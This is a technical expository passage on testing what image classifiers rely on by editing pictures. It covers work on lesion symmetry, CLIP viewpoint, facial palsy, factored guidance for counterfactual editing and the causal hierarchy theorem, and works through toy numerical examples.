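The 200 invented lesions can show how often this might happen. Suppose a classifier outputs "melanoma" if a lesion is asymmetric or has high colour variance, or both. On average, 110 of the lesions have high colour variance, and editing only their symmetry never changes the output. For the other 90, the output depends only on symmetry. An experimenter who picked one lesion at random would have a 55% chance of finding no effect, even though the classifier uses symmetry.

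### Toy animals on a turntable

For their third source of pictures, Penzel and Denzler put a toy elephant, a toy giraffe and a toy stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed a full rotation of each. They used CLIP to measure how well each photograph matched ten descriptions of each animal, such as "standing elephant". The stegosaurus matched its own descriptions best when it stood sideways to the camera and worst when it faced towards or away from it. Near the angles where it matched worst, it matched the descriptions of the other two animals better than it did at other angles. CLIP still identified all three toys correctly at every angle.

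The elephant and the giraffe did not follow the third toy's pattern. Both matched best shortly after half a turn, when the giraffe's head appeared from the side. The claim that CLIP prefers side views would be wrong for two of the three toys.

This experiment avoids both weaknesses of the text instructions, because it involved no editor and each step of the turntable is a known angle. But although a turn is a definite intervention on the toy, it changes many properties of the picture. A stegosaurus is narrow and nearly symmetric from the front, and wide and asymmetric from the side. The photographs therefore show the effect of the angle, but not whether CLIP responded to the width of the outline, its symmetry or the visible plates.

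### Facial symmetry

In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) edited facial symmetry, a feature much closer to a lesion's symmetry. Classifiers that recognise emotions from faces do worse on patients with facial palsy, in whom nerve damage prevents one side of the face from moving normally. Büchner and colleagues wanted to know whether the lack of symmetry was a reason.

Büchner and colleagues used FLAME, a three-dimensional model of the human head, which represents an expression as a list of 50 numbers that determines how far each point of the face moves from its resting position. They multiplied the movement on both sides by a number t, so that the face goes from neutral at t = 0 to the full expression at t = 1. They also multiplied the movement on the left side by a second number, s. Setting s = 1 leaves the left side's movement unchanged, and setting s = 0 keeps that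 side still. They kept the person's identity, the lighting and the camera the same throughout.

For every classifier and emotion, a search first found the expression that the classifier recognised most strongly. Büchner and colleagues then rendered the face for many values of s and t. Their score is the average slope of the output F in the direction of s:

∫∫ ∂F/∂s ds dt, with s and t running from 0 to 1.

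A positive score means that the classifier gives higher outputs to more symmetric faces. Because this score keeps the sign of the slopes, unlike the later property gradient, the inner integral is F(1, t) − F(0, t). The score therefore equals the average difference in the classifier's output between the fully symmetric face and the face with a motionless left side. It is a causal concept effect with s as the feature, and it does not depend on the outputs at intermediate values of s.

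Büchner and colleagues found that reducing facial symmetry significantly lowered the outputs of all 17 classifiers they tested. This agrees with how the classifiers behave on photographs of healthy people and of patients. The rendered faces look different from photographs, which could affect the size of the outputs, but Büchner and colleagues reply that they only compare rendered faces with one another.

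The head model has separate settings for identity, lighting and expression, so the experiment controls more side effects than a text instruction could. But s is not a measure of symmetry, and lowering it also removes part of the expression. A classifier might then give a lower score for "happy" because the smile is weaker.

A classifier can ignore symmetry and still get a clearly positive score. Suppose its output is the average movement of the two sides, t(1 + s)/2. The slope in the direction of s is t/2, which averages 0.25. A fairer test would compare two faces with the same total movement, such as a full smile on one side (s = 0, t = 1) and half a smile on both (s = 1, t = 0.5). This classifier outputs 0.5 for both. Both combinations lie within the range that Büchner and colleagues rendered, so the comparison would need no new pictures.

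The edit may still be the right one for the medical question, because lowering s reduces movement on one side of the face, as palsy does. The experiment supports the claim that the classifiers will underrate the expressions of patients with palsy, but it gives less support to the claim that the classifiers respond to symmetry itself.

### Removing the features that dermatologists use

Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did the reverse and tried to remove a feature from every picture in a collection. The ABCDE rule for melanoma adds E, for evolution over time, to the naked-eye ABCD rule. Public collections seldom include follow-up pictures, so they tested only the first four letters:

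- Asymmetry: they centred the lesion, rotated the picture at random, and replaced everything with mirror images of the top right quarter.
- Border: they covered the edge of the lesion with a thick, smooth black line.
- Colour: they converted the picture to grey levels. In a more extreme version, they kept only the lesion's mask, a white shape on black.
- Diameter: they cropped or extended the picture until the lesion filled 80% of it.

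Two networks from a recent competition winner's design were trained on 46,379 pictures, once on the originals and once on each altered version. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a network gave a random melanoma a higher score than a random other lesion. The test pictures were altered in the same way as the training pictures. They came either from the same public collections or from a hospital in Modena whose pictures were not used in training.

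| Alteration | EfficientNet-B3, public | EfficientNet-B3, hospital | ResNet-152, public | ResNet-152, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.7 | 79.8 | 95.7 | 78.7 |
| asymmetry removed | 94.5 | 76.9 | 91.9 | 73.4 |
| border covered | 96.1 | 79.0 | 94.6 | 75.6 |
| grey levels only | 95.6 | 76.7 | 94.2 | 68.6 |
| mask only | 80.2 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 68.8 |
| size equalised | 97.2 | 81.0 | 95.5 | 76.6 |

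On the public images, removing any one feature lowered performance by at most four points, as long as the inside of the lesion remained visible. Equalising the size slightly improved EfficientNet-B3's results. Bolelli and colleagues conclude that the remaining features are enough for good classification.

The apparent size of the loss depends on the measure. Without asymmetry, EfficientNet-B3 lost only about two points on the ranking measure. But when lesions with a predicted melanoma probability above 0.5 were classified as melanoma, the share of melanomas that the network recognised fell from 72% to 54%. Lowering this cut-off recovers most of the missed melanomas but causes more false alarms.

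Even a large loss would be hard to attribute to asymmetry, because mirroring one quarter of a lesion also discards the other three, along with any informative spots or streaks in them. The other edits are no more precise, since the black line still follows the lesion's rough outline and a grey picture still contains the variance in brightness.

More importantly, Bolelli and colleagues trained a new network for each alteration, so their results do not show what the original network used. Among the 200 invented lesions, asymmetry and high colour variance are equally good signs of melanoma. A classifier that uses only asymmetry is right for 85% of them. If one removes asymmetry from all the pictures and trains a new classifier, it can use colour variance instead and will still be right for 85%, even though the original classifier used only asymmetry.

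To study the original network, one would keep its weights fixed and run it on the altered images. But its training images included no lesions with a thick black outline, so its scores might drop for that reason alone. Retraining the network on altered images avoids this problem, but the results then no longer describe the original network.

An edit can remove less information than intended. Bissoto and colleagues covered lesions with black boxes and found that networks could still identify melanomas fairly well, which suggested that the networks relied on irrelevant clues in the surrounding skin. Bolelli and colleagues object that a box around a lesion still reveals its size. When they ranked lesions by box size alone, without a network, a melanoma ranked above a non-melanoma lesion 71.5% of the time. Ranking by the area of the lesion mask gave 72.2%.

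When they enlarged the boxes to cover at least 70% of the picture, as in the earlier study, the ranking by size was right only 62.2% of the time. Bissoto's networks had reached 71.2% with such boxes. The two figures come from different sets of pictures, but size probably explains only part of the earlier result. The objection is still a useful warning for anyone who edits multi-pixel features, because painting over every pixel of a lesion can leave its area visible.

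### Finding properties worth editing

All of these experiments start with a property that someone already suspects. Penzel and Denzler list this as a limitation and suggest combining their method with others that search for properties.

A generator can suggest which edits to try. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for this called StylEx. It trains a generator together with the classifier under study, so that the classifier gives a reconstructed picture nearly the same scores as the original. Without this requirement, the generator could leave out details that matter only to the classifier. StylEx then shifts the generator's internal style settings one at a time and keeps those that change the classifier's output most. A person compares the pictures before and after each shift and names the difference.

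For features computed from many pixels, the weakest step is naming what changed. If a shift makes a lesion both larger and more ragged, one viewer may call the change "area" and another "border". Computing the known features from their formulas for both pictures would at least show which of them had changed and by how much.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automate the search in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, using an agent built on a language model. The agent proposes a property that the classifier may rely on, tests it on suitable pictures, and revises its proposal based on the scores. It then checks whether its explanation fits the classifier's behaviour, and runs another round of experiments if it does not. Li and colleagues evaluated the agent on 130 models that they had designed to depend on particular properties, and found that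 self-checking improved its answers.

Such an agent can try many more ideas than a person would have patience for, but it states them in words, which can be ambiguous. If it proposes "asymmetric lesions", the image model that makes the test pictures could draw lesions shaped like half a disc, lesions with a slot in the edge or lesions with a ragged outline. Experimenters still have to measure what else changed in those pictures before they rely on the answer.

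## Keeping other properties fixed when one is edited

An edit that makes a lesion asymmetric may also change its area, border and colours. Some of these changes may be consequences the edit should have, depending on what the experimenter wants to know.

### Direct and total effects

Penzel and Denzler tested age classifiers by asking the image editor only for grey hair. One could object that the face should have aged too, because people with grey hair usually have older faces. Suppose the original picture shows a young man with brown hair, and a classifier's score for "old" rises by 0.5 for wrinkles and by 0.4 for grey hair.

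| Edited picture | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| young face, grey hair | +0.4 |
| old face, brown hair | +0.5 |
| old face, grey hair | +0.9 |

Grey hair doesn't cause wrinkles, so we keep the face young when measuring the effect of hair colour. Ageing causes both wrinkles and grey hair. Its direct effect, with hair colour fixed, is 0.5. Its total effect also includes any change in hair colour it causes, so it is 0.9 if this man would go grey with age and 0.5 if he wouldn't.

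Which of the two pictures with an old face to use depends on the question. We need the total effect to predict how the classifier will rate the same customers in thirty years. But to find out whether the classifier responds to wrinkles, we need the direct effect, because a classifier that used only hair would also show a total effect of ageing.

Computing the total effect requires a causal diagram, which records which properties depend on which. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses one for brain scans. In its diagram, a smaller brain leads to larger ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the brain's centre. Editing the brain's volume must therefore change the ventricles too, but editing the ventricles must leave the brain's volume unchanged, because it is a cause of their size and not an effect.

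For a lesion, the formulas don't supply such a diagram. Growth changes both the lesion's area and its border length, but area does not cause border length. If the disc of radius 20 doubles in area and stays round, its border grows from 125.7 to 177.7 pixels, and the border-length model's output rises by 0.52. This rise is a total effect of growth, assuming lesions keep their shape as they grow. The direct effect of a larger area can't be measured on this disc, because no shape with the same border length has a larger area.

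### Why image editors change properties that occur together

A generative model learns from pictures and their labels which properties occur together. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, describe an invented collection of faces in which 60% of the old people are men, compared with 40% of the young people. Grey hair occurs in 40% of the old and 20% of the young. An editor that makes a young woman look more like the typical old person in this collection may therefore turn her hair grey and also make her look more like a man. Ageing causes grey hair and does not change anyone's sex, but in the data both hair colour and sex are correlated with age.

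Even an editor that receives each property as a separate input can change the wrong ones. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace one cause to the setting that controls an edit's strength. They use a common procedure for editing a picture:

1. Run the generator backwards to find the noise that would have produced the picture, given its true attributes.
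2. Change one attribute, along with any that depend on it according to a causal diagram.
3. Run the generator forwards from the same noise with the new attributes.

The third step uses the same guidance formula as Penzel and Denzler's editor, with ε for the estimated noise and ω for the strength:

ε(without c) + ω · (ε(with c) − ε(without c)).

But c is now a list of every attribute, including those that should stay the same. If the edit is to make a young woman smile, c is "smiling, female, young", and a larger ω strengthens all three.

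Guidance weights a picture x in proportion to p(x) · p(c | x)^ω. Suppose two possible results are equally common, with equally clear smiles and equally young faces, but the first looks female with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7. At ω = 1, guidance favours the first by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. At ω = 3, the factor is (0.9/0.7)³, or about 2.1, so the edit tends to make the face more feminine even though that change wasn't requested. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. In one of their examples, a strong instruction to smile also made a person look older and added glasses.

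### Separate weights for separate attributes

Their remedy, factored classifier-free guidance, divides the attributes into two groups. The affected group contains the edited attribute and everything that depends on it, and the invariant group contains the rest. Each group has its own weight:

ε(without c) + ω_aff · (ε(affected only) − ε(without c)) + ω_inv · (ε(invariant only) − ε(without c)).

To condition on only the affected attributes, the method blanks out the invariant ones, and vice versa. The generator needs no retraining if it already encodes each attribute separately, but each step requires three noise estimates instead of two.

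Xia and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs of faces, using three attributes: smiling, male and young. A separate classifier scored the edited pictures. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the classifier ranked a picture that should have the attribute above one that should not. For an unedited attribute, a rise in this percentage means that the edit has exaggerated the attribute as a side effect. The last column gives the average pixel error after editing a picture and then reversing the edit.

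| Edited attribute | Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | ω = 1 | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 | 0.113 |
| smiling | ω = 3 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 0.263 |
| smiling | ω_aff = 3, ω_inv = 1.2 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 0.177 |
| male | ω = 1 | 86.6 | 91.8 | 79.8 | 0.115 |
| male | ω = 3 | 98.2 | 99.2 | 90.2 | 0.267 |
| male | ω_aff = 3, ω_inv = 1.2 | 87.4 | 99.7 | 75.9 | 0.188 |
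| young | ω = 1 | 87.5 | 95.7 | 62.3 | 0.115 |
| young | ω = 3 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 77.7 | 0.261 |
| young | ω_aff = 3, ω_inv = 1.2 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 0.188 |

With a single weight of 3, editing the smile raised the figure for "young" by almost 12 points. With separate weights, that figure fell by 1 point and the smile was slightly easier to recognise. The method also made age edits much more effective.

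However, those edits of age lowered the figure for "male" from 95.7 to 90.0, so a person's sex became harder to recognise. Xia and colleagues treat lower figures for unedited attributes as better, but for someone testing a classifier, a change in either direction is a side effect. The drop may have occurred because the method assumes the two groups are independent given the noisy picture, whereas "male" and "young" are correlated at −0.33 in the collection. Reversing an edit still left more error than it did at ω = 1.

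The results for chest X-rays are relevant to the effusion test that Sani and colleagues suggested. Editing the effusion with a single weight of 3 made the patient's sex and race easier to recognise, by 5.3 points on average. With separate weights, the increase was only 0.6 points, and the edit itself was slightly more effective. In mammograms, a strong edit of breast density also added circular skin markers to the image, but separate weights prevented this.

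Applying the method to lesions would require a generator that takes area, symmetry and the other features as inputs. The formulas that compute these features could supply the training labels. But Xia and colleagues advise putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group. Grouping area with border length would strengthen both when only one should change. The method also has no weight for a property that is not one of the inputs.

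### Criteria for judging an edited picture

Researchers judge image editors by several criteria. Let F(x, a, a′) be the picture an editor returns when asked to change the attributes of picture x from a to a′, and let d be a distance between pictures.

| Criterion | Test | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| composition | request no change and compare the result with the original | d(x, F(x, a, a)) |
| effectiveness | measure the attribute in the result and compare it with the requested value | L(a′, measured value in F(x, a, a′)) |
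| reversibility | make the edit, reverse it and compare the result with the original | d(x, F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a)) |

L measures error, and lower values are better in all three rows. Xia and colleagues and *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) give essentially the same definitions. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds minimality, the requirement that only the edited attribute change. It measures this with a compressed representation of the pictures, in which the edited picture should move away from its old category, but no farther than real examples of the new category.

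No single criterion is enough to judge an editor. An editor that returned every picture unchanged would have perfect composition and reversibility, and one that ignored the original and drew a new picture with the requested attributes could be highly effective. Even a combination of criteria can miss a failure. Vishnubhatla and colleagues found that a generator they had trained from scratch produced similar faces from many different originals, and neither effectiveness nor distance from the original revealed this.

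The criteria also leave an edit ambiguous. Edits A and B of the disc both produce exactly the requested symmetry score, so they are equally effective, but they move the border-length model's output in opposite directions.

Recent benchmarks show how these aims conflict. Vishnubhatla and colleagues enlarged the ventricles in brain scans of 91 people, with three slices per person, and compared two ways of editing with the same generator. The first converts the picture back to noise and then generates a picture from that noise. The second changes the picture directly, without the noise step, by adding up the differences between the generator's predictions for the new and old attributes. The distances in the table estimate how different two pictures look to a person.

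| | Through noise | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| share of the requested change achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| median distance between original and edited picture | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| distance from the original after undoing the edit | 0.4345 | 0.0470 |
| unstable results | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

The direct route makes only about half of the requested change, so there is less to undo. That can't explain the whole difference, because undoing an edit through noise left the picture almost three times as far from the original as the typical edited picture had been. A weak edit with few side effects is often better for testing a classifier, since one can measure how much the ventricles grew and relate the classifier's output to that growth.

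Side effects can be larger than errors in the edit itself. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) edited the volumes of brain regions with several kinds of generator. For four regions, all the generators had larger errors on the volumes that should have stayed the same than on the volume being edited.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem implies

Better training on more photographs would not solve the whole problem. The causal hierarchy theorem covers three kinds of question, from lowest to highest: what occurs together, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened to a particular individual if something had been different. Data of one kind almost never determine the answers to questions of a higher kind. Pan and Bareinboim apply the theorem to image editing, where how a picture would look if the person were older is a question of the third kind.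 They prove that labelled photographs almost never determine the answer, and that even adding the correct causal diagram isn't enough.

The example concerns a young man without grey hair. The table describes three processes that could have produced the same collection of faces, in which 40% of the old people and 20% of the young have grey hair. The last column shows the invented age classifier's output for the edited pictures.

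| How hair colour arises | Chance that the man goes grey if made old | Average change in the "old" score |
|---|---|---|
| unrelated causes determine it in youth and in old age | 0.40 | +0.66 |
| 20% are grey at any age, and ageing turns a quarter of the others grey | 0.25 | +0.60 |
| a hidden cause of the person's age also determines hair colour, and ageing has no effect | 0 | +0.50 |

An editor could reproduce the collection perfectly and still follow the wrong row. A causal diagram in which age affects hair colour rules out the third process but not the other two. Even an experiment that made people older at random could not distinguish those two, because 40% would end up with grey hair under both, and the processes differ only in which people go grey.

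The diagram and the data together set limits. People without grey hair in youth, who make up 80%, must account for at least half of the 40% and could account for all of it. The man's chance of going grey is therefore between 0.25 and 0.50, and the total effect of ageing on the classifier is between 0.60 and 0.70.

Properties without labels are even less constrained. In another of Pan and Bareinboim's examples, two processes fit the same data and the same diagram, but ageing leaves a smile unchanged in one and always reverses it in the other. Pan and Bareinboim therefore propose a weaker requirement, in which the user names a care set of labelled properties that matter for the question, and the editor has to keep only these within the limits set by the data and the diagram. If the care set is sex and age, a man must stay a man when he is made older, but his hair and smile may change in any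 way.

The theorem limits what one can know about which edited picture is right, but the classifier's response to any given edited picture can still be measured, whatever process governs hair colour in real people. For a direct effect, the experimenter has specified that the other properties should stay the same, so any edited picture in which they do is enough. However, an editor trained on photographs is not guaranteed to produce one.

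### Inspecting each edit

Penzel and Denzler accept that the theorem applies to the editors they used. They reply that a person can check each edited picture to see whether the right property changed, an idea they relate to the care set. They also note that their main editor learned from artificial pairs of before-and-after pictures, which are closer to interventional data than ordinary photographs are.

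Penzel and Denzler's experiments show why the check is necessary. They asked the editor to darken or brighten the background of pictures of cats and dogs and to keep the fur colour unchanged. In one picture of a cat, the background hardly changed while the cat changed more. In a picture of a dog, the background changed as requested, but the whole dog changed too. They suspect that both failures are examples of what the theorem describes, and that such edits were rare in the editor's training data.

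Penzel and Denzler replaced the editor with a formula that darkens or brightens pixels more strongly the closer they are to the picture's edge. This assumes the animal is in the middle. When it isn't, the formula changes the animal too, and the network trained on unbiased data classified some of the altered dogs as cats. They attribute this to the formula's effect on the animals. Hand-built edits therefore also need to be checked for unintended changes to other properties.

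People can see from the edited images that a dog has turned into a different dog. Visual inspection works less well for features computed from many pixels, because few people would notice that a lesion's border had become 5% longer. Calculating the border's length with its formula would reveal that change, but neither inspection nor calculation will find a change in a property that nobody thought to check.

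### Three edits and three equations

An experimenter who can measure an edit's side effects can sometimes subtract them instead of preventing them. For the disc of radius 20, this takes a third edit, C, which replaces the disc with one of half the area (radius 14.1).

| | Change in symmetry score | Change in area | Change in border length | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A: half of the disc | −1 | −628 | −22.8 | −0.228 |
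| Edit B: half-disc of the original area | −1 | 0 | +19.8 | +0.198 |
| Edit C: smaller disc | 0 | −628 | −36.8 | −0.368 |

Let s be the effect of one point of symmetry, a the effect of one pixel of area and b the effect of one pixel of border length. If the effects simply add up, then

- −s − 628a − 22.8b = −0.228
- −s + 19.8b = 0.198
- −628a − 36.8b = −0.368

Subtracting the second and third equations from the first removes s and a and leaves −5.8b = −0.058, so b = 0.01. The third equation then gives a = 0, and the second gives s = 0. These values are correct for the border-length model, even though no edit changed only one property. They are direct effects, but the total effect of a loss of symmetry would also include 0.01 for every pixel by which the border typically lengthens when real lesions lose their symmetry.

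The solution is sensitive to small errors because b depends on a difference of only 5.8 pixels of border. If the measured output change for edit A were −0.238 instead of −0.228, b would rise to 0.0117. Symmetry would then appear to have an effect of 0.034 per point, and halving the area would appear to raise the output by 0.063.

Choosing better edits reduces this problem. The rectangle of 44.4 by 28.3 pixels has the same area and the same symmetry score of 2 as the disc, but its border is 19.8 pixels longer. If it replaces edit A, b is the change in output divided by 19.8, and an error of 0.01 in the measured change shifts b by only 0.0005.

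The equations also assume that each effect is linear and that no other property changed by the edits affects the output. Suppose the model's output is actually the border index. Edits A and B both lower the index by 0.25, and edit C leaves it unchanged. The equations then give s = 0.25, a = 0 and b = 0, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model uses only symmetry. They couldn't detect the error from the calculation, because these three equations have an exact solution for any three measured outputs.

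A fourth edit, changing the disc to the rectangle, can expose the mistake. This solution predicts no change in output, because the symmetry score and area stay the same and it treats border length as having no effect. But the border-index model's output would fall by 0.25.
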